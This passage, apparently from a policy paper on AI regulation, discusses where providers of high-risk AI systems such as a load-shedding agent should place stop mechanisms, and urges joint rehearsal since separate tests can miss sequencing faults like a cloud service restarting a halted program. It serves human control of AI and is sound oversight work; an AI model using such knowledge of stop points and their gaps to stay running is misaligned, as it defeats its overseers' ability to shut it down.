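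Requiring providers to arrange a stop at all six sites would still be excessive for most high-risk systems. A credit-scoring classifier, for example, needs only one reliable stop. Even for the load-shedding agent, the benefits are clearest at the gateway, the program's server and the model provider's account controls, where a halt affects only this agent. Stopping the chips or the power supply would also cut off other customers, so it makes more sense to let public authorities do this in an emergency than to require every provider to arrange it.

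If a stop requires several companies to act, they should rehearse it together. Separate tests could all pass and still miss a fault in the sequence, such as a cloud service that restarts the program just after the model provider has unblocked the account.
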